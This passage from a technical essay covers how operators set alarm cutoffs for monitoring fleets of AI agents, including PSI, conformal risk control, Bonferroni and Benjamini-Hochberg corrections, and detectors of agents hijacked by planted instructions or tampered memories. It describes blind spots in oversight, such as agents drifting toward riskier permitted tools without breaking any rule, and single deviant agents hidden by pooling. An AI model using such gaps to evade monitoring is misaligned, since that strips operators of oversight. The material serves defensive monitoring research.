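This can produce a PSI cutoff derived from harm. Suppose the operator has 199 past days on which someone has added up the unjustified refunds, and caps each day's loss at $1,000. A day's loss counts only if PSI stays below the cutoff, because an alarm would have led someone to step in. To keep the undetected loss at or below $50 a day on average, the total over the past days plus $1,000 can be at most 200 × $50, or $10,000. The operator picks the highest PSI cutoff that would have missed no more than $9,000 in losses. If PSI is unrelated to unjustified refunds, this cutoff may be so low that most days trigger an alarm, which at least shows that PSI is the wrong score for detecting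 them. The method's weak point is its assumption that days are exchangeable, which a model update can break by changing how much loss goes with a given PSI.

The guarantee also covers only the average. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a target of missing at most 10% of polyp pixels in medical images. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, about 45% of the splits missed more than 10%.

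Researchers have since used the method to decide which actions an agent may take without approval. *CORA* (2026) gives each action of a phone-operating agent a risk score and blocks those above a cutoff. With 999 past actions and a limit of 1%, the cutoff may let through at most nine past harmful actions. With a limit of 0.1%, it may let through none, and with fewer than 999 past actions no cutoff meets that limit. Rare harms are therefore a problem for this method too, but the operator can see the problem before deployment.

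*CORA* interprets the 1% as the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, but the formula limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and allowed. If the guard blocks half the proposals, up to 2% of the actions the agent carries out could be harmful.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi, 2026) limits the harmful share of the actions a system takes, at every point in a single deployment. The method runs an e-process for each candidate cutoff and uses the most permissive cutoff that has passed. The limit is α plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of actions, so it is loosest early in the deployment.

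A guard of this kind must refuse some cases if the agent makes more errors than the operator accepts. According to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026), if an agent's average loss is μ and the operator's limit is α, the guard must refuse at least (μ − α)/(M − α) of cases, where M is the largest possible loss. If 5% of refunds are unjustified and the limit is 1%, the guard must refuse at least about 4% of refunds, and this minimum is enough only if every refund it refuses is unjustified.

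If the loss is an average, the guarantee can miss the harm that matters. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* warns of this for the fields of a tool call. If a call has ten fields, and the recipient field is wrong 10% of the time and each of the others 1%, the average error is 1.9%, which meets a limit of 2%. The paper therefore sets a separate limit for each kind of field.

The loss may also fall and then rise as the guard gets stricter, as it does for a shop that counts both bad refunds and wrongly delayed customers. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee can then fail almost completely, with an expected loss close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the requirement that the loss move in only one direction with stability, which roughly means that one additional case must not change the result much.

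### Whether divergence predicts damage

Operators who can measure losses have little need for a divergence score. Many can't, and a PSI alarm is useful to them only if shifts and damage tend to occur together.

The largest count comes from experiments by Amoukou and colleagues. They left parts of the data out of training, gradually brought the missing cases back and recorded which shifts raised the error. A test with true labels found that average error increased in 1,218 of 7,273 shifts, or 17%. The researchers designed these shifts to expose weaknesses in the models, so the share among ordinary shifts may be lower. But the test needs enough data to detect an increase, so some of the remaining 83% probably did a little harm. When harm was defined instead as an increase in the share of cases with large errors, 2,971 shifts, or 41%, counted as harmful.

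These figures show that a shift is often harmless, but not whether larger shifts do more harm. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated two credit portfolios. The one with the higher PSI had a nearly constant default rate, while risk rose in the one with the lower PSI. This suggests that a larger shift can do less harm, but they built both cases to make that point, and two cases can't establish how often it happens.

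The evidence is even weaker for AI agents. Bhardwaj calls Jensen-Shannon divergence a "leading indicator" that picks up unusual tool use or hedging language before the agent breaks a rule. The experiments didn't test whether these changes come first, and average drift didn't change in the ablation, so that doesn't support the claim either. Higher drift goes with lower compliance across the seven models, but the drift score includes compliance, so this would be true even if divergence were pure noise.

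The same experiments also raise doubts about the measurement of harm, and a cutoff based on measured losses can't be more reliable than the measurement. Sessions under a contract had between 5.2 and 6.8 soft violations on average, and sessions without one had at most 0.3. Bhardwaj attributes the difference to contracts making violations visible. But Bhardwaj checked the sessions without a contract afterwards with the same evaluator, so visibility alone can't explain a gap this large. Either the contract changed how the agents behaved or the evaluator judged the two groups differently.

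### Drifting without breaking a rule

Operators who distrust divergence scores often rely on rules that block forbidden actions. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, proves that such rules can miss drift entirely when a system checks actions one at a time against a fixed list. If acceptable behavior includes a limit on proportions, such as a minimum share of safe tools, an agent can violate that limit using only permitted actions. Its log will contain no rule violations, and neither will a well-behaved agent's, so nothing computed from rule violations can tell the two apart. Fernandez also mixes the two patterns of behavior in different proportions to construct a sequence in which the deviation keeps growing but no rule is ever broken.

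The theorem needs the limit on proportions, but its formal conditions leave that limit out. This gap would disappear if acceptable behavior simply meant obeying the rules.

In Fernandez's example, a simulated agent has six tools. The two safe tools fall from 72% to 26% of its actions, while two moderately risky ones, for writing and sending, rise from 20% to 70%. The rules could not detect this change because none of the six tools was on the forbidden list. The deviation score rises from 0.154 before the drift to 0.217 after it, so a cutoff would have to fall within that narrow gap.

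Whether this drift is harmful depends on the weight given to each tool. Fernandez weights the safe tools at 0.1, the moderate ones at 0.5 and 0.6, and the riskiest two at 0.85 and 0.9. By those weights, the agent has become more dangerous. But the riskiest tools fell from 8% to 4% of its actions, so an operator who worries only about those would consider it safer. The proof establishes that the rules can fail to detect drift in behavior, but not whether that drift is harmful.

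### A score that includes outcomes

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *DriftGuard* that a change in action alone does not establish that anything important has changed, so they add consequences to the score. They test an agent's stored memories, which an attacker can tamper with, by running the agent twice from the same point, once with the memory intact and once with its suspicious content removed. They record whether the next action changed, whether a successful attack or a policy violation disappeared, and whether a failed task succeeded. They repeat each pair three times and take the majority result.

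Running every task twice is too slow for live use, so a smaller model learns to predict the four results. The system flags a memory if any of the four predicted probabilities exceeds a cutoff. This weakens the original idea, because a memory that is likely to change the action still gets flagged even when it is likely to do no harm.

In tests on three benchmarks, removing the action label from training reduced accuracy more than removing the attack or violation label. On one benchmark, a standard measure of detection quality fell from 0.24 to 0.18. But a model trained without the action label was bound to do worse, because the overall label the system aims to predict also counts a change in action as drift. The drop is therefore not good evidence that changes in action are informative about harm.

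Pan and colleagues chose the cutoffs that maximized F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms without considering how much harm each does. The cutoffs were 0.033, 0.081 and 0.093 on three sets of tasks. Under the rule that weighs these harms, if the predicted probabilities are accurate, an alarm is worthwhile when the probability p satisfies p/(1 − p) > harm from a false alarm / harm from a miss. A cutoff of 0.033 is therefore right if a miss does 29 times as much harm as a false alarm, and 0.093 is right if it does about ten times as much. Those ratios may be reasonable for tampered memories, where a false alarm only leads another model to rewrite a harmless note. But the F1 calculation didn't use them, and an operator for whom the ratio is different should choose a different cutoff.

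### Harms nobody thought to measure

A loss-based monitor detects only the losses that someone has defined. If the support agent starts putting customers' home addresses in its replies, a judge who checks refunds won't notice. A divergence score that covers response length or tool-call order might rise and lead someone to read the logs and find the addresses. Divergence also needs no labels, so it can raise an alarm on the first day, while a bank has to wait a year to learn about defaults. Fernandez's proof supports this reply where rules are concerned, because a rule can't cover a harm its author didn't foresee.

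The reply is a good reason to keep a divergence score running next to a loss-based monitor, but it holds only for unforeseen harms that noticeably move the logged distribution. A leak that rises from one action in 1,000 to five in 1,000 would barely change the score. The reply also doesn't provide a cutoff, because nobody can estimate the size or probability of a harm they haven't thought of, or set a tolerance for it, so none of the calculations above apply. The operator can still decide how many unexplained alarms a month the staff have time to investigate, and set the cutoff to produce about that many.

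## Many agents and many metrics at once

A team that has time to investigate a few unexplained alarms a month will get far more than that if it monitors a whole fleet of agents. Suppose a company runs 1,000 support agents and tests each one weekly at the 5% level. If ten agents have changed and the test has 80% power to detect their changes, the company can expect 8 true alarms each week and about 50 false ones from the 990 unchanged agents, so only about 14% of its alarms are real.

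If π is the share of agents that have changed, the share of alarms that are real is

π · power / (π · power + (1 − π) · false alarm rate)

With π at 1%, even 100% power raises the result only to 17%. The company has to cut the false alarm rate to do much better.

Testing more metrics makes the problem worse. If the company tests the twelve components of Rath's stability index separately, it runs 12,000 tests a week. If each of the ten changed agents has changed on just one metric, there are still 8 true alarms but now about 600 false ones, so 1.3% of alarms are real. If the metrics are independent, each week 46% of the unchanged agents have at least one false alarm.

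### Detectors of hijacked agents

The same arithmetic applies to security monitors, which look for agents following instructions an attacker has planted in a web page or email. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. Successful hijacks are probably much rarer in practice.

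They then tested several detectors themselves. One, a logistic regression on tool counts and simple behavioral features, ranked a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time. It caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. Half the sessions in the test set were attacks, so about 80% of its alarms were real. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real, or one true alarm for every 12 false ones. At an attack rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% would be real.

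The share of alarms that were real also depended on the kind of harmless session. At the 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were deliberately confusing. A detector that read the full text of each session raised no false alarms, but it had learned the templates that generated the benchmark, and it flagged nothing on a second benchmark.

New tools also make cutoffs unreliable. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools and kept the same cutoff, the false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% for the logistic regression and from 4.5% to 74% for a neural network that reads the sequence of calls. A company that gives its whole fleet of agents a new set of tools could therefore get hundreds of false alarms in one day.

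### Dividing the false alarm rate

The Bonferroni correction divides the false alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the fleet at or below 5% a week, each of the 1,000 agents gets a level of 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so the correction works however strongly the agents depend on one another.

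For an agent with four action types and 500 actions in each window, the chi-square approximation then gives a PSI cutoff of 0.090, compared with 0.031 for a single agent. The 0.090 cutoff is close to the 0.1 used in credit scoring only by coincidence. With 200 actions per window, the cutoff is 0.23, and with 5,000 it is 0.009. With 500 actions and 10,000 agents, it is 0.11. The approximation is also less reliable for events this rare, and checking it takes about a million simulated windows, because only about 50 of them would exceed the cutoff.

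The correction makes real changes much harder to detect. With 500 actions per window, the chance of detecting the running example's rise in refunds from 5% to 8% falls from about 48% to about 2%. In the fleet of 1,000, a test that caught real changes 80% of the time at the 5% level now catches them about 12% of the time. The company can expect about one true alarm a week instead of eight, and almost no false ones.

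The table applies the correction to three kinds of monitor.

| Requirement | One agent | 1,000 agents | 1,000 agents, 12 metrics each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level for each test | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.0000042 |
| PSI cutoff, 4 categories, 500 actions | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.11 |
| Past windows for a conformal p-value | 19 | 19,999 | 239,999 |
| Cutoff on the wealth in a betting test | 20 | 20,000 | 240,000 |
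| Actions an ideal bettor needs to detect the example shift | 260 | 860 | 1,080 |

The betting test scales best. The bettor's wealth grows exponentially once an agent has changed, so raising the cutoff a thousandfold only slightly more than triples the wait. The conformal monitor scales worst, since 19,999 weekly windows would take 383 years to collect. The company could combine the histories of all its agents and have 20,000 windows after 20 weeks, but this works only if the agents are interchangeable. A billing agent's history is little help in judging what is normal for an agent that handles lost parcels.

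Ranking whole weeks requires much less history. The operator records the highest score in the fleet for each past week. An alarm is raised when this week's highest score exceeds nearly all of those. Nineteen comparable weeks are enough to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% a week. This method also accounts for agents whose scores move together, because each week's maximum already includes the effect of that correlation. However, the agent with the noisiest score sets the cutoff for all agents, so the operator should first put the scores on a common scale.

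### Limiting the share of false alarms

A company with 1,000 agents may not mind one false alarm if nine others are real. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, or BH, which dates from 1995, therefore limits the false discovery rate. This is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, counted as zero if there are none. For K agents and a limit of α, the procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
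2. Compare the k-th smallest with k · α/K.
3. Find the largest k that passes, and raise an alarm for the k agents with the smallest p-values.

Here is the procedure for ten agents with a limit of 10%.

| Rank k | p-value | Limit, k × 0.01 | Passes | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.03 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.04 | Yes | Yes |
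| 5 | 0.046 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.078 | 0.06 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.090 | 0.07 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.08 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.09 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.10 | No | No |

The largest k that passes is 5, so five agents get an alarm, including the third, even though its p-value is above its own limit. Without correction, a 10% level would flag seven agents, and Bonferroni at 10% would flag only the first.

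With BH, each changed agent is easier to detect when more agents have changed. If 100 of the 1,000 agents change by the amount in the fleet example, BH with a limit of 10% detects about half of them, while Bonferroni at 5% still detects about 12%. If only one agent has changed, its p-value usually has to be no larger than BH's first limit, α/K, which is also the Bonferroni cutoff.

*A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) presents a version of BH that never raises fewer alarms than the original and sometimes raises more. With a limit of 10%, it increased discoveries from 12 to 15 in a dataset with 34 hypotheses and from 1,605 to 1,688 in one with 7,128. The gain is largest when many hypotheses are false, so a fleet with ten changed agents in 1,000 would gain little.

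### Alarms that arrive over time

BH needs all the p-values at once, but a fleet produces new ones every week. The company can run BH separately each week with a limit of 10%. In a year when nothing changes, it would then have false alarms in at most about five of the 52 weeks, on average.

Online procedures instead limit the false discovery rate over the whole stream of tests. One simple rule, called LOND, divides α among all future tests in shares that add up to 1. Each test's significance level is its share of α multiplied by one plus the number of alarms so far, so each alarm raises the levels of later tests. For independent tests, this keeps the false discovery rate at or below α. But because the shares add up to 1, they have to shrink toward zero. With an α of 5% and a share of 1/(t(t + 1)) for test number t, the first test gets a level of 2.5%. After a year of weekly tests on 1,000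 agents, the level is about 2 in 100 billion, before the multiplication for past alarms. Shares that shrink more slowly would give these late tests a higher level.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, identified a conflict between limiting how often false alarms occur and controlling the false discovery rate. Monitors with no end date usually do only the first, so even an unchanged fleet eventually produces a false alarm. If the operator waits for that first alarm before looking at the report, every alarm in the report is false, and the false discovery rate at that moment is 100% no matter how long the wait was.

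Their solution is to let the permitted error grow with the expected monitoring time. Each agent has its own detector, such as the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. The monitor flags r agents if the r-th highest detector value is at least

K / (α · r)

To keep the false discovery rate at or below 5% for a report made at any time within H steps, the operator sets α to 0.05/H. With 1,000 agents, one bet a day on each and a horizon of 30 days, an agent flagged alone needs a value of 600,000. If ten agents are flagged together, each needs 60,000. For the running example's shift, an ideal bettor would reach 600,000 after about 1,160 actions, or roughly six days, and 60,000 after about 960 actions, or roughly five days.

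Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent streams for 400 steps, with an error budget of 5%. The streams that changed did so at step 101. The table compares how long different monitors took to flag 80% of them.

| Monitor | Chance of any false alarm if nothing changes | Steps, 10 changed streams | Steps, 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, not corrected for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
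| Same cutoff for every stream, corrected | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| Cutoff that falls as more streams are flagged | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| SHEREF, which limits the false discovery rate at each fixed time | 5.9% | 77 | 68 |

The last monitor is faster but has a weaker guarantee, because its limit on the false discovery rate applies to a report at a time chosen in advance, not to one triggered by the first alarm. For example, an older method that also limits the false discovery rate to 5% at each fixed time had raised a false alarm by step 400 in 91% of runs in which nothing changed.

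For a fleet, the guarantee covers only the agents that are flagged now, not a ticket queue that collects every past alarm. It also requires each agent's bets to be fair given what all the agents have done, not just its own log, because a customer who gets a refund from one agent may then try another. Fleets also gain and lose agents, and *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025), the source of SHEREF, handles the equivalent problem for sensors that join and leave a network.

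### Agents that fail together

Agents that share a model, prompt or tool often change together. When a provider updates the model, all 1,000 agents may shift on the same day, and the alarms are all true but have one cause. Agents can also share noise, as when a holiday promotion raises every agent's refund share without changing how they decide. Shared noise leaves the fleet example's average of 50 false alarms a week the same, but there may be five in most weeks and several hundred in a few.

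*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, August 2026) measured how strongly agents' failures are correlated. The researchers gave retail and financial tasks to pairs of agents, with the first agent handing its work to the second. Ordinary code, not a language model, checked whether each agent had broken a hard rule. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and sample sizes in advance and ran 18,000 tasks, 6,000 with each of three second agents. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B.

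| Second agent | Its failure rate | Both fail, if independent | Both failed | Both failed, among tasks with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 37% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90.0% |
| Ministral 8B, same vendor | 51% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 73.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B, different vendor | 37% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79.5% |

So two copies of one model failed together about two and a half times as often as independent agents would. Using a different model reduced the overlap. Changing the vendor as well made no consistent difference. The overlap was lower for Ministral than for Gemma because Ministral failed more often.

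In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can cause the second one's, but the same pattern appeared in two other arrangements where the agents worked in parallel and never saw each other's output. Task difficulty probably explains some of the remaining overlap, because both agents always worked on the same task, and even agents on different models shared most of their failures. Agents in a support fleet serve different customers, so the 90% doesn't apply to their weekly divergence scores, but it does show that an operator shouldn't assume independence.

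### What dependence does to the corrections

Bonferroni stays valid under any dependence between the tests, but it can be stricter than necessary. If the 1,000 agents form ten groups whose members' scores always move identically, there are only ten distinct tests, and a PSI cutoff of 0.051 would be enough instead of 0.090.

BH is guaranteed to keep the false discovery rate within its limit when tests are independent, or when they have a certain kind of positive dependence, in which a low p-value for one unchanged agent never makes low p-values for the others less likely. Tests that react to changes in either direction can violate this condition, and PSI is one of them because it rises whether refunds go up or down. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives an example, found by GPT-5.6 Pro, in which BH with a 1% limit has a false discovery rate above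 1.04% on correlated two-sided tests of normally distributed data. Statisticians had believed for about twenty years that BH kept to its limit for all such tests.

That excess is tiny, but it can be larger in other cases. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) constructs examples in which the ratio of the actual false discovery rate to the limit α grows at least as fast as √ln(1/α) as α shrinks. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) proves that the rate is at most of order α · ln(1/α). This bound goes to zero with α, so an operator can still make the rate as small as desired by choosing a small enough α.

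For a fleet, week-to-week variation in the share of alarms that are false is a bigger concern. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 tests with the false discovery rate limited to 10% and a tenth of the null hypotheses false. The average share of false alarms was close to 9% with or without correlation, but a typical correlation of 0.1 between tests raised the standard deviation of that share from about 1 percentage point to about 5. The share may therefore be near zero in one week and a fifth in another, so an operator can easily misjudge the monitor from a single week.

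The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure limits the false discovery rate under any dependence. It runs BH with α divided by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

which is 7.5 for 1,000 agents and 10 for 12,000 tests. In the list of ten agents above, the divisor is 2.9, and only the first agent would still get an alarm. For a fleet of 1,000 with one changed agent, the procedure is 7.5 times stricter than Bonferroni, which is also valid under any dependence. It becomes the more lenient of the two only when it flags at least eight agents.

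*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) gives a procedure, e-BH, that avoids this penalty. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when nothing has changed, such as the bettor's wealth at the moment the operator looks. e-BH finds the largest k for which the k-th highest e-value is at least K/(αk), then flags the k agents with the highest e-values.

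To prove this, suppose the procedure flags R agents. Every flagged agent's e-value e is at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αe/K. The share of flags that are false alarms is the sum of 1/R over the unchanged agents that were flagged. It can't exceed the sum of αe/K over all unchanged agents, and that sum averages at most α because each e averages at most 1. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the agents are correlated, so the proof needs no assumption about dependence.

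e-BH has lower power when good p-values are available. One way to convert a p-value into an e-value is 1/√p − 1. This turns a p-value of 0.00005 into an e-value of 140, far below the 20,000 that a single agent in a fleet of 1,000 needs at a 5% limit. Reaching 20,000 would take a p-value of about 0.0000000025. e-BH therefore suits operators who already run betting tests. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* notes that they can apply it to the current wealth of all the bettors at any time, even one they choose after seeing the data. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) gives versions of both e-BH and Benjamini-Yekutieli that never raise fewer alarms than the originals.

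### Pooling the fleet

The operator can pool the agents' logs and test the fleet as one large agent instead of testing each agent separately. This reveals small shifts that all the agents share. Suppose a prompt edit raises every agent's refund share from 5% to 5.3%. That increase is too small to detect in one agent's 200 daily actions, where it is a fifth of a standard error, but it is six standard errors in the fleet's 200,000.

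The figure of six standard errors holds only if the actions are independent. If every pair of the day's actions has a correlation of 0.0001, perhaps because of the weather or a sale, the 200,000 actions carry as much information as about 9,500 independent ones, and the shift is only 1.3 standard errors. Correlations too small to matter for one agent can therefore account for most of the error in a pooled score.

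Pooling can also hide a single bad agent. If one agent's refund rate jumps from 5% to 50%, it issues 90 extra refunds a day. The jump is obvious in the agent's own log, but the fleet's refund rate rises only from 5% to 5.045%, an increase of less than one standard error. Opposite shifts can also cancel out, for example if half the agents become more generous and the other half stricter.

Averaging the e-values avoids both problems. The average of several e-values is itself an e-value, however they depend on one another. If one agent's bettor reaches 20,000 and the other 999 lose everything, the average is 20, which is enough for a fleet-wide alarm at the 5% level. However, averaging doesn't combine many weak signals into a strong one. Multiplying the e-values would, but that requires independence.

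Wang and Ramdas suggest testing groups first and then individuals. The operator could group agents by model or prompt version, test each group's average e-value, and then test the individual agents in the suspicious groups. This saves work but doesn't lower the cutoff for each agent, because if the first step leaves 50 of 1,000 agents, e-BH has to run on them with a limit of α · 50/1,000.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared their method with detectors that test only whether any stream has changed. Those detectors usually raised an alarm sooner, especially when many streams changed, but they don't identify which ones. Knowing which streams changed matters little after a model update, because the operator rolls back the update for everyone, but it matters a lot when a customer has tricked one agent into giving away money.

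Comparing each agent with the rest of the fleet in the same week is better than comparing it with the past for finding an agent that behaves unusually, since a holiday or a sale affects both sides of the comparison. For the same reason, this method cannot detect a change that affects all agents equally, so the operator also needs the comparison with the past.

### The one agent that matters

Every correction in this section makes it harder to detect a single changed agent, and that agent may be the one leaking customer data. In the fleet example, Bonferroni detects a changed agent only 12% of the time. BH does little better when few agents have changed, and its limit ignores severity. If the monitor correctly flags 90 agents because of harmless prompt edits, a limit of 10% permits ten false alarms as well, and a missed leak doesn't count toward that limit.

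One remedy is to give important agents more of the error budget. Wang and Ramdas show that an operator can multiply each e-value by a weight, as long as the weights are fixed in advance and average 1. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 agents can make large payments. If each of them gets a weight of 10, each of the others gets about 0.53. A payment agent then triggers an alarm on its own at a wealth of 2,000 instead of 20,000. An ideal bettor detects the running example's shift in a payment agent after 660 actions instead of 860. For the other agents, the wait grows only to about 920 actions.

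Another remedy is to respond in stages, requiring stronger evidence for responses that take more work. The company could keep the 5% level for the first stage and accept about 58 alarms a week. It would then automatically retest the flagged agents on the following week's log before anyone reviews them. If the second test has the same power and false alarm rate, about 6.4 true alarms and 2.5 false ones remain, so 72% are real. Someone then reads about nine logs, and the company finds more than five times as many changed agents as it would with Bonferroni, though a week later.

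The second test should use a new reference window, so that one unlucky window can't cause both alarms. A week's delay may be too long for some harms. For those, the first alarm can trigger a minor, reversible restriction, such as a temporary cap on refund size.

A long list of mostly false alarms can be worth checking. At a 2% attack rate, the logistic regression that Abbasi and colleagues tested flags 203 of every 1,000 sessions. An analyst who spends five minutes on each needs 17 hours to check them all and finds 15 of the 20 hijacks, or about one an hour. That is a good use of time if a hijacked agent can empty an account, but hard to justify if it can only send a rude reply.

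If a company uses the agents' own language model to check the alarms, the model may make the same mistakes as the agents. In the study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, when both agents used the same model, the second failed 92% of the tasks that the first had failed. When the second used Gemma instead, it failed 87%. Those agents were doing tasks, not reviewing alarms, so the figures for reviewers may be different. Code avoids this problem where it can do the check, for instance by comparing each refund with the order record.
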